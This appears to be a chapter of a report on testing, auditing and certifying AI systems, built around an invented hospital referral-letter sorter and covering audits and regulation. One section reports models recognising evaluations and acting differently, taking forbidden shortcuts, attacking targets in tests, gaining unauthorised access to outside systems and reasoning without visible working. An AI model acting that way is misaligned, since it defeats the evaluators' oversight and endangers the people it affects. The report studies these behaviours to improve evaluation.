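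The larger problem is that some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose there are really 250 failures, of which 50 are easy to find and 200 are hard. Team A finds 60% of the easy ones and team B finds 40%, but each finds only 5% of the hard ones. On average, team A finds 40 failures (30 easy and 10 hard) and team B finds 30 (20 easy and 10 hard). The teams have about 12 easy failures in common and almost no hard ones. These are almost exactly the results above, but about 192 failures remain unseen instead of 42. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy failures, so it makes both teams look better at searching than they are.

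Teams that use the same tools or the same published list of tests will also find too many of the same failures, which again makes the estimate too low. If the hospital assigns one team to cancer letters and the other to heart letters, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The teams also need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same, such as whether one repair would prevent both.

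Because the failures vary and the teams are similar, 42 is probably a minimum. It also counts kinds of failure, not harmed patients. One of the 42 might affect a letter every week, while the other 41 never occur.

Anthropic's search for security incidents in 2026 had a similar weakness. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. That scan had missed a set of records that contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million records, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million selected by an initial filter. The later scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but the people who designed the larger scan already knew about the four, and it could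 have missed an incident that neither the filter nor Claude tended to notice.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for the newest models. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4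 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during Anthropic's behavioural tests and had another model judge the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

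*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result is still relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

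*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a difference in the opposite direction. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence named what the benchmark measured. A model that wrongly guesses a test's purpose may fail it for reasons that would never arise in real use.

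### What evaluators can still infer

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a failure. Taken at face value, these runs support a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In the worst case, though, the model would behave well whenever it considered that it might be in a test. If that happened in 96% of runs, only 12 would be informative, and they would support only a rate below about 22%. If evaluators instead discarded 43% of the runs, the remaining 171 would support a rate below about 1.7%. Neither correction is safe, because the runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test may also be the ones with the least temptation to misbehave.

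Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They repeated the conditions of AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Since Hsu and Arnesen found worse behaviour in tests than in use, the rate of bad behaviour in tests may still overstate the rate in use.

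A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening. One sign is that models can work out more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about 6 minutes.

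Knowing that it is being tested is unlikely to help the letter sorter catch a symptom in a scan too blurred for it to read. That knowledge probably matters more when the system has to choose whether to obey a rule, admit a mistake or use a permission.

Realistic tests reduce the problem by removing clues that the system is being tested. The hospital can put real letters through the software that staff will use, at the usual times and without a label such as "test patient". It can then run the same letters again with an added sentence saying that the test measures missed urgent cases. If the system misses six letters without the sentence and none with it, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. The hospital should then distrust the scores from any test that the system could recognise. Matching results are weaker evidence that the scores can be trusted,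 since the system may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing test results with similar decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids this difficulty but is possible only once the system is in use.

A test can be realistic without letting the system affect anyone. AISI had given its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its testing: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. The hospital can similarly test its system on real letters without giving it access to live bookings, while staff continue to decide which queue each patient joins.

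## Independent assessment and certification

The hospital in the invented example can test the letter sorter on its own letters, but it can't see the supplier's training data, the test results the supplier left out of its brochure, or the urgent letters the system missed at other hospitals. The supplier can see most of this but wants to make a sale. An outside assessor could examine both sides' evidence if both agree to share it and someone pays for the assessment.

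### The maker, the buyer and the outsider

| Assessor | Access | Who pays | Who may publish | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Everything about how it built the system, but few customers' real cases | The supplier | The supplier, which can keep bad results to itself | What the supplier tested and chose to report |
| The hospital | Its own letters, staff and patients' outcomes, but only the system's outputs | The hospital | The hospital, unless the contract forbids it | A miss rate at this hospital, for this version |
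| An independent body | Whatever the supplier and hospital agree to show it | Usually the supplier, sometimes a buyer, regulator or charity | Whoever the contract names | Whether a claim holds, within the agreed scope |

Suppliers still have to test their own systems, since nobody else knows them as well. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that large AI developers founded, argues that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Developers have an interest in this view, but *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, also calls both internal and independent assessment important and says independent evaluations will often start from a self-assessment.

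An outside assessor's value depends heavily on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how the most capable models were being assessed in December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send a model queries and read its answers. With that access, an assessor could count the letter sorter's misses, which the hospital could do itself. To add anything, the assessor would need some of the material that the UK government lists in its roadmap, such as training data, the model's parameters, and records of how the supplier monitors and updates the system. The assessor could then check whether the supplier trained the system on the hospital's test letters.

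The right to publish can matter as much as the assessor's honesty. Suppose ten assessors each run the 299-letter test, on different letters, for a supplier whose system misses exactly 1% of urgent letters. The chance that at least one of them finds no misses is about 40%. If the supplier may publish only that result, buyers will see an honest report from an independent assessor and draw the wrong conclusion. The supplier and assessor should therefore agree before testing that every buyer can see the result.

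Some people use "third party" more loosely than ISO/IEC, whose definition excludes users. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025), a doctoral student at MIT, counts testers with a special arrangement, such as UK AISI, as second parties, and any user, journalist or researcher who finds a flaw as a third party. Together, these third parties speak more languages and know more professions than any company's test team, but companies have given them little reason to report flaws. Google paid researchers about $12 million in a year for finding flaws in its software. When Longpre spoke, people who found other kinds of AI flaw had no comparable legal protection and hardly any prospect of payment. Many told nobody, emailed one company or posted on social media. The hospital can cheaply improve on this by giving family doctors a named person to contact about a suspicious grade.

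### Certified processes, tested products and audited claims

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI work within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities, monitor its systems and correct problems, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, so Anthropic's was probably still valid when Claude Code got worse for some users in spring 2026. Anthropic responded to the complaints roughly as a well-managed organisation should, so the decline doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake. But a customer couldn't have used the certificate to work out how often Claude Code would fail, before or after the decline.

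Testing a product against a standard can produce a failure rate, but only for the tasks tested. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). The service combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security, with a certificate called AIUC-1. For the certificate, assessors test AI agents and retest them every quarter. If those tests include no referral letters, the hospital learns nothing from a pass about missed letters. Even if the tests include suitable letters, the hospital would need to know the pass mark, because one test might require a system to miss less than 1% of them and another less than 5%.

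An auditor can also examine a developer's claim. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Such a review can show whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion and what evidence is missing. It includes a failure rate only if the developer claimed one. If the letter sorter's supplier claims a miss rate below 1%, an auditor can ask how many urgent letters the supplier tested, who graded them and whether the supplier left out any runs.

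These approaches can be combined. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a framework that scores both how well an organisation followed good practice and how good the results were. The hospital should ask for the two scores separately, because excellent paperwork could offset a poor miss rate in a combined score.

### How regulators match the evidence to the harm

Aviation regulators ask for more evidence about software whose failure would do more harm. The standard DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft.

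| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
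| No effect on safety | E | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Levels A and C differ most in who does the checking. Level C has only nine fewer objectives than level A, but the number that someone other than the original developer must check falls from 30 to 5. Meeting all 71 of level A's objectives still doesn't prove the very low failure rate that aviation aims for. The coverage tests would also be nearly useless for a letter sorter, because a neural network runs almost the same code for every letter. A handful of letters could run all of that code and leave most of what the model has learned untested.

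When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, US regulations (14 C.F.R. § 21.16) direct the FAA to write special conditions that establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA thus asks for different evidence about a new design but doesn't require it to be safer than an old one. Manufacturers also need approval for later changes. The process is relatively simple for minor changes, but after a significant change, the affected parts may have to meet the latest rules instead of those that applied to the original design.

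In the United States, the FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. When a device in the middle class needs clearance, its maker usually shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Devices in the highest class generally need premarket approval, for which the maker usually submits clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. A device with no equivalent goes into the highest class by default, even if its risks are modest, unless the maker persuades the FDA to reclassify it. Novelty therefore matters more here than in aviation, because it can change the whole procedure. A weakness of relying on equivalence is that a new letter sorter could match an old one without anybody showing that either missed fewer than 1% of urgent letters. Some authorities instead allow limited use while evidence accumulates, as Utah did in its agreement on AI prescription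 renewals.

The FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan" for AI devices that will change. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Under such a plan, the letter sorter's supplier might propose to retrain the model every year and release it only if it passes the 1% test on fresh letters. Replacing the model with another company's would be outside that plan.

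The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by use. Its high-risk category includes AI in certain products covered by other EU safety laws, and a list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow human oversight. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, but the act gives no number. The list of uses includes emergency patient triage but not sorting ordinary referral letters, so the letter sorter would probably come under the act only as a medical device.

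Outside bodies don't check every high-risk system. For seven of the eight areas, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessment in some cases, particularly when the maker hasn't followed recognised standards. Products such as medical devices follow the procedures in the laws that cover them, which often require an outside assessment.

The act sets the same technical requirements for new and old systems with the same use, but many systems already on the market when the rules start to apply need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as in the FDA's scheme. As Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month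 Compliance Reprieve*, a buyer takes on the maker's duties if it substantially modifies a supplier's system, sells it under its own name or puts it to a high-risk use. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into an emergency triage tool could therefore become responsible for proving that the tool complied.

Most of these high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU's member states gave final approval to amendments in June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for the listed uses moved by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now August 2028. The duties are unchanged. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026.

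Unfinished standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that makers could follow to show compliance. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first of these to reach public consultation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are more cosmetic than real because they mainly provide more time. Whether the extra time helps will depend on whether the standards specify tests and limits or only require companies to have a process for choosing them.

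### American accords and state laws

The US federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers of control, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

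Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the same promise while undergoing very different assessments. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because a company could hire the same firm to design its safety controls and then to judge them.

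Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York has a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

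These laws will probably give the hospital little direct help. They apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, so a small supplier that builds a letter sorter on such a model probably won't be covered. The laws also concentrate on severe risks to the public. Brundage and colleagues compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with four categories of risk, and found that the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Auditors in Illinois might find that a developer ignores its own safety rules, which a buyer would want to know, but they are unlikely to check how often the sorter misplaces letters.

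The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published two analyses of this growing set of rules in September 2026. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise, but warns that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend, and disagree about which risks are most important. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* distinguishes between proposals to audit particular uses, license private bodies to certify models, create a single testing body, require government approval before release, and place assessors inside AI companies. Any of these schemes, if badly designed, could overlook the most serious harms or protect companies more than the public.

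The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke it. A certification scheme with similar discretion would have the same problem. For example, if the letter sorter's supplier can call its product "administrative support", it may never need an assessment.

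### The UK roadmap

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 deals mainly with assessors. More than 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but buyers had few ways to tell good companies from bad. Qualifications for assessors existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government considered three ways to raise quality.

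| Option | What somebody would approve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual assessor | Training and agreed skills don't exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | The assessment firm | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

The UK government chose to start with professional certification. It planned a consortium to write a code of ethics, define the necessary skills and work out what information assessors need. It also set aside £11 million for new assessment methods. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported the consortium's launch in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing. UKAS was also piloting accreditation for firms that issue ISO/IEC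 42001 certificates.

The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products. Leaving this until later is sensible, because a product certificate from an incompetent assessor would be worse than none. But the hospital may soon be able to hire a certified assessor who examines an accredited firm's management process, and still have no certified letter sorter to buy. The accountants' body ICAEW notes in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assessors can already use ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, although people disagree about whether it is sufficient for AI.

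### Who pays the assessor

An assessor who depends on a developer for income, access or a future job has a reason to judge its systems leniently. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published conditions for independent assessments called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions leave large gaps. For one item, evaluators report whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors while evaluating the system. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who expects a job offer next month, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

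In Bak-Coleman's first example, METR's assessment of Anthropic before Anthropic's stock market flotation included an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company, and the form still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. In the second, OpenAI chose Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire the year before. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

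These cases show that a reader who saw only the completed checklist could miss a relevant connection, though not that anyone changed a finding. A longer disclosure period would largely fix this gap in disclosure. Banning everyone with such connections would be harder, since many people who know how to test the most capable models learned to do so at the companies that build them. American heart specialists compromise when they write treatment guidelines by letting an expert with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI assessor could similarly let a former employee explain how a system works while somebody else writes the conclusions.

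Disclosure doesn't remove the financial incentive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer hire ten assessors and choose its favourite. But the proposed fee scheme is optional, so the developers with most to hide could stay out unless a law or a large customer required them to join. Having other income also weakens an assessor's incentive to please developers. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten the group's existence.

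### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also rely on a developer's employees to tell them what to look for. This later became the subject of a public dispute. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

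The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts can't be reconciled without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A developer still has legitimate secrets during an evaluation. But if employees don't know which conversations could end their careers, they are likely to tell an assessor as little as possible, even when the company has promised full access. The developer and assessor can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing which staff may talk, what they may share and how they can raise a concern without a manager's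 approval. The hospital could put a similar clause in its contract with the supplier, since the engineer who knows about the pasted-in letters may not attend the sales meetings.

### Too few assessors and unfinished standards

Better rules on independence could make assessors scarcer. UK firms already reported difficulty finding people who understand machine learning, law and AI governance, and many trained their own staff because suitable courses were lacking or expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several organisations share an audit, so that no single one needs every skill. The European think tank interface wants governments to support new assessors through grants and competitions. Both would take time. Meanwhile, hospitals that buy the same version of the letter sorter could jointly pay for one examination of the supplier's records, and each test the sorter on its own local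 letters. All the hospitals would then be relying on the same assessor, including any mistakes it made.

Immature standards are harder to work around. The UK roadmap warns that certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, but buyers need some way to compare products now. An assessor can work without an official standard if the customer supplies a precise claim, such as the hospital's requirement of 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 1% of urgent letters. The report then has to describe the letters, the grading and the exclusions in enough detail for another assessor to repeat the work. This approach works better for counting missed letters than for judging whether a model might deceive its developer, where experts still disagree about what to measure.

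Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information, less trust in the company's statements and a wider look at the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

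These levels would be useful because a two-day review and a six-month investigation may both now be described as "independently assessed". But the levels grade the examination, not the system. An auditor could do excellent level 2 work and conclude that a product is unsafe, so a supplier shouldn't be able to advertise the level without the findings. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that perform or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which is a reason to let buyers and regulators help define the levels.

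### Certificates that outlast the version tested

Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate from an outside body can last up to four years for a high-risk use listed in the Act and up to five for a regulated product. Few AI products will stay the same for that long. The Act reduces this problem by requiring a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but someone first has to notice the change and decide that it is substantial. The supplier usually knows the most about the change but also has the most to lose from a new assessment.

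Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can mislead from the start if it covers a company's best-known product while the company runs a riskier one internally. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would still review slow-changing matters, such as management, periodically. A new release or serious incident would lead to an extra review, and between reviews, software would check for smaller changes, such as a relaxed filter.

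AIUC-1's quarterly retesting is a large improvement on a certificate that lasts for years, but a system can still get worse between tests. The invented hospital receives about 500 urgent letters each quarter. If an update raised the miss rate from 1% to 3% the day after a test, the system would miss about 15 of those letters instead of 5 before the next test. An automatic check of the version number would cost very little and could alert the hospital to the update the same day, as long as the supplier changes the number whenever it changes anything that affects the results.

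The hospital could write these terms into the assessor's contract. The report would name the model version, the prompt and the kinds of letter tested, state how many letters were urgent and how many of those were missed, and list what the assessor couldn't examine. It would also disclose who paid for the assessment and any connections the assessor had with the supplier over the previous four years. The hospital would receive the report at the same time as the supplier. The assessor's conclusion would lapse when the model or prompt changed. A supplier might have good reasons to refuse some of these terms, such as another customer's confidentiality. But if it insisted on choosing which results the hospital could see, the hospital should treat the report as the supplier's own evidence.

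## Deciding whether the system is fit for the use

At the end of testing, the invented hospital has results showing no errors on 299 urgent letters, a list of faults from the red-team test and perhaps an assessor's report. Someone must then decide whether this evidence justifies letting the system sort letters. Safety engineers usually set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. They call it a safety case when it deals only with safety.

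### Claims, arguments and evidence

Zhao and colleagues use a common notation in which the author starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until a test result or document can support each directly. The author also writes down the context and any assumptions. People often leave out the argument, which is the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim, because it seems obvious.

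The following short case for the letter sorter uses invented results. Its main claim is that the system can sort typed letters about adults without staff reading those it marks routine. One link in the case is weak, and readers may want to look for it before going on.

| | Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The system misses at most 1% of urgent letters | The contracted version missed none of 299, drawn at random from all of last year's letters and graded by two consultants | A system that missed more than 1% would rarely get all 299 right |
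| B | It marks at most 5% of routine letters urgent | It did so for 30 of 1,000 from the same source | The true rate is very unlikely to be above about 4% |
| C | If nobody corrects a miss, the patient dies in at most 1% of cases | A national audit of 20,000 delayed urgent referrals found 160 deaths | The hospital's patients resemble those in the audit |
| D | Family doctors catch at least 90% of misses | Doctors searched 1,000 graded letters for mistakes and found 465 of the 500 urgent letters wrongly marked routine | Doctors will see every grade the same day and can challenge it |
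| E | At most 1 urgent letter in 100,000 leads to a death | Claims A, C and D | 1% × 1% × 10% |

D has the weakest support. The doctors in that test knew they were looking for mistakes, and half of the letters contained one. In use, nobody will ask doctors to look for mistakes, and fewer than one in 1,500 letters marked routine will actually be urgent. If the letters come from 200 doctors, each will see such a mistake about once every ten years. If they catch only 30% of these mistakes, the death rate in E rises to 7 in 100,000, seven times the limit, even though A is as well supported as before.

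The numbers in row D are accurate, so the flaw is easy to miss. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which counts an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself rests on factual, objective data. The doctors did find 465 of the 500, but they were searching during the test, so the result doesn't support a claim about a year in which they won't be searching.

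### Looking for reasons the case could be wrong

A defeater is reviewers' term for a possible reason to reject a claim or its evidence. Reviewers might ask whether family doctors have changed their referral form since last year, whether the supplier saw any of the 299 letters, or whether the audit in row C included patients as old as the hospital's. The author can answer a defeater with evidence, narrow the main claim until the defeater no longer applies, or leave it unresolved and show it to the decision-maker. For example, the hospital could answer the objection to row D by showing doctors some deliberately wrong grades during their normal work, while staff put those patients in the right queue. The doctors would know about the test in advance, but not when it would happen.

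In a purely verbal review, a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic to allow for degrees of doubt. For *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, they calculate

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

A system in their example found 2,334 traffic cones in test images and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001, and they then add to the uncertainty because the images may not be representative. Readers can use such numbers to see which claims rest on little data, but can easily misread them. The 0.956 is almost exactly the share of cones the system found, not a 96% chance that the system is good enough. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, the same counts would show that the system almost certainly fails. For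 a case as short as the hospital's, a plain list of unanswered objections is probably more useful.

### Settling the rule before the results

The hospital should write its decision rule before anyone sees the final results. If the board saw the results before setting a limit and learned that the system had missed 4 of 299 urgent letters, somebody would point out that 1.3% is still better than the staff's 2%. That may be a good reason to accept a looser limit, but the board could have considered it before the test. A board that wants to change the limit afterwards should record why and run the test again on new letters.

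Some limits should be absolute, so that a system that breaks one is refused however good its other results are. The hospital might refuse any system that changes a booking without permission, even if it misses no urgent letters and saves thousands of hours. Without such a limit, the saved hours could outweigh the unauthorised changes in a weighted score. The hospital should keep the list of absolute limits short, because if the list is long, a good system will eventually fail one by chance.

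The rule should also name one person to make the decision. A medical director who must sign the decision has more reason to read row D carefully than a member of a twelve-person committee. The person named shouldn't be the manager whose budget receives the savings.

That person needs to be able to say no. If the hospital has already paid for three years and dismissed the staff who sort the letters, a refusal would leave nobody to do the work. The contract should let the hospital withdraw without a penalty until that person decides, and the staff should stay at least until then. Pan and colleagues similarly want engineers to write the case before a system gets more autonomy.

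### The cost of each kind of mistake

The hospital could mistakenly accept a bad system or reject a good one. In this invented example, a good system misses 1% of urgent letters, a bad one misses 6%, and staff miss 2%. Over a year, accepting the bad system would delay 80 more patients than keeping the staff would, and rejecting the good system would delay 20 more than using it would.

Call the cost of accepting a bad system *A* and the cost of rejecting a good one *R*. Accepting is better on average when the chance that the system is good is above

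*A* / (*A* + *R*)

With costs of 80 and 20, the threshold is 80%. The table shows the threshold for other situations. Its last two columns give the most misses the hospital should tolerate in a test if it thought beforehand that the system was equally likely to be good or bad.

| Situation | *A* | *R* | Accept if the chance that it is good is above | Most misses in 50 urgent letters | Most misses in 299 |
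|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice binds the hospital for a year | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 | 7 |
| The same, but staff time saved is worth as much as 20 avoided delays | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1 | 8 |
| The hospital would notice a bad system and remove it after three weeks | 4.6 | 20 | 19% | 2 | 9 |
| Rejection only delays a good system by three months | 80 | 5 | 94% | No result is good enough | 6 |

Being able to remove a bad system quickly changes the threshold most, from 80% to 19%. The losses from a wrong decision matter much more when the test is short. With 299 letters, they move the pass mark only between 6 and 9 misses, because the two kinds of system usually give very different results. With 50 letters, they can settle the decision whatever the result. In the last row, even a test with no misses leaves a 7% chance that the system is bad, which is too high when waiting does little harm.

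These pass marks are looser than the hospital's test, which allows no misses in 299, because they assume that every system misses either 1% or 6%. A real system with 7 misses in 299 is more likely to miss around 2%, like the staff. The calculation is useful for checking whether a threshold is roughly sensible and for making people state how they weigh misses against staff time. It shouldn't replace the 1% limit, because the hospital set that limit to protect patients and the calculation would allow more misses in order to save staff time.

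### The possible decisions

The hospital doesn't have to choose between full use and none.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Reject | The system breaks an absolute limit, or misses so many letters that even good reviewers couldn't make up for it |
| Test more | The results fit both a good and a bad system, and the hospital planned for an extension |
| Allow, with a person checking every output | The system hasn't met the limit alone, but measurements show that the system and its reviewers meet it together |
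| Allow for some cases only | The system meets the limit for a kind of letter that the hospital chose in advance and can identify reliably |
| Allow without review | The system meets every limit alone, and the hospital can notice mistakes and correct them in time |

More testing is a poor choice when no test the hospital can afford could change its decision. Asking for more tests can also become a way of refusing the system without admitting it, so the hospital should state which result would lead it to accept.

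Approving a system for only some cases is the easiest decision to get wrong, because the hospital may pick the cases after seeing the results. Suppose the 299 letters are split evenly among 20 departments, about 15 each. A system that misses 2% everywhere would, by luck, have a perfect score in about 15 of the 20 departments. If a manager approved it for those departments, it would still break the limit in all of them.

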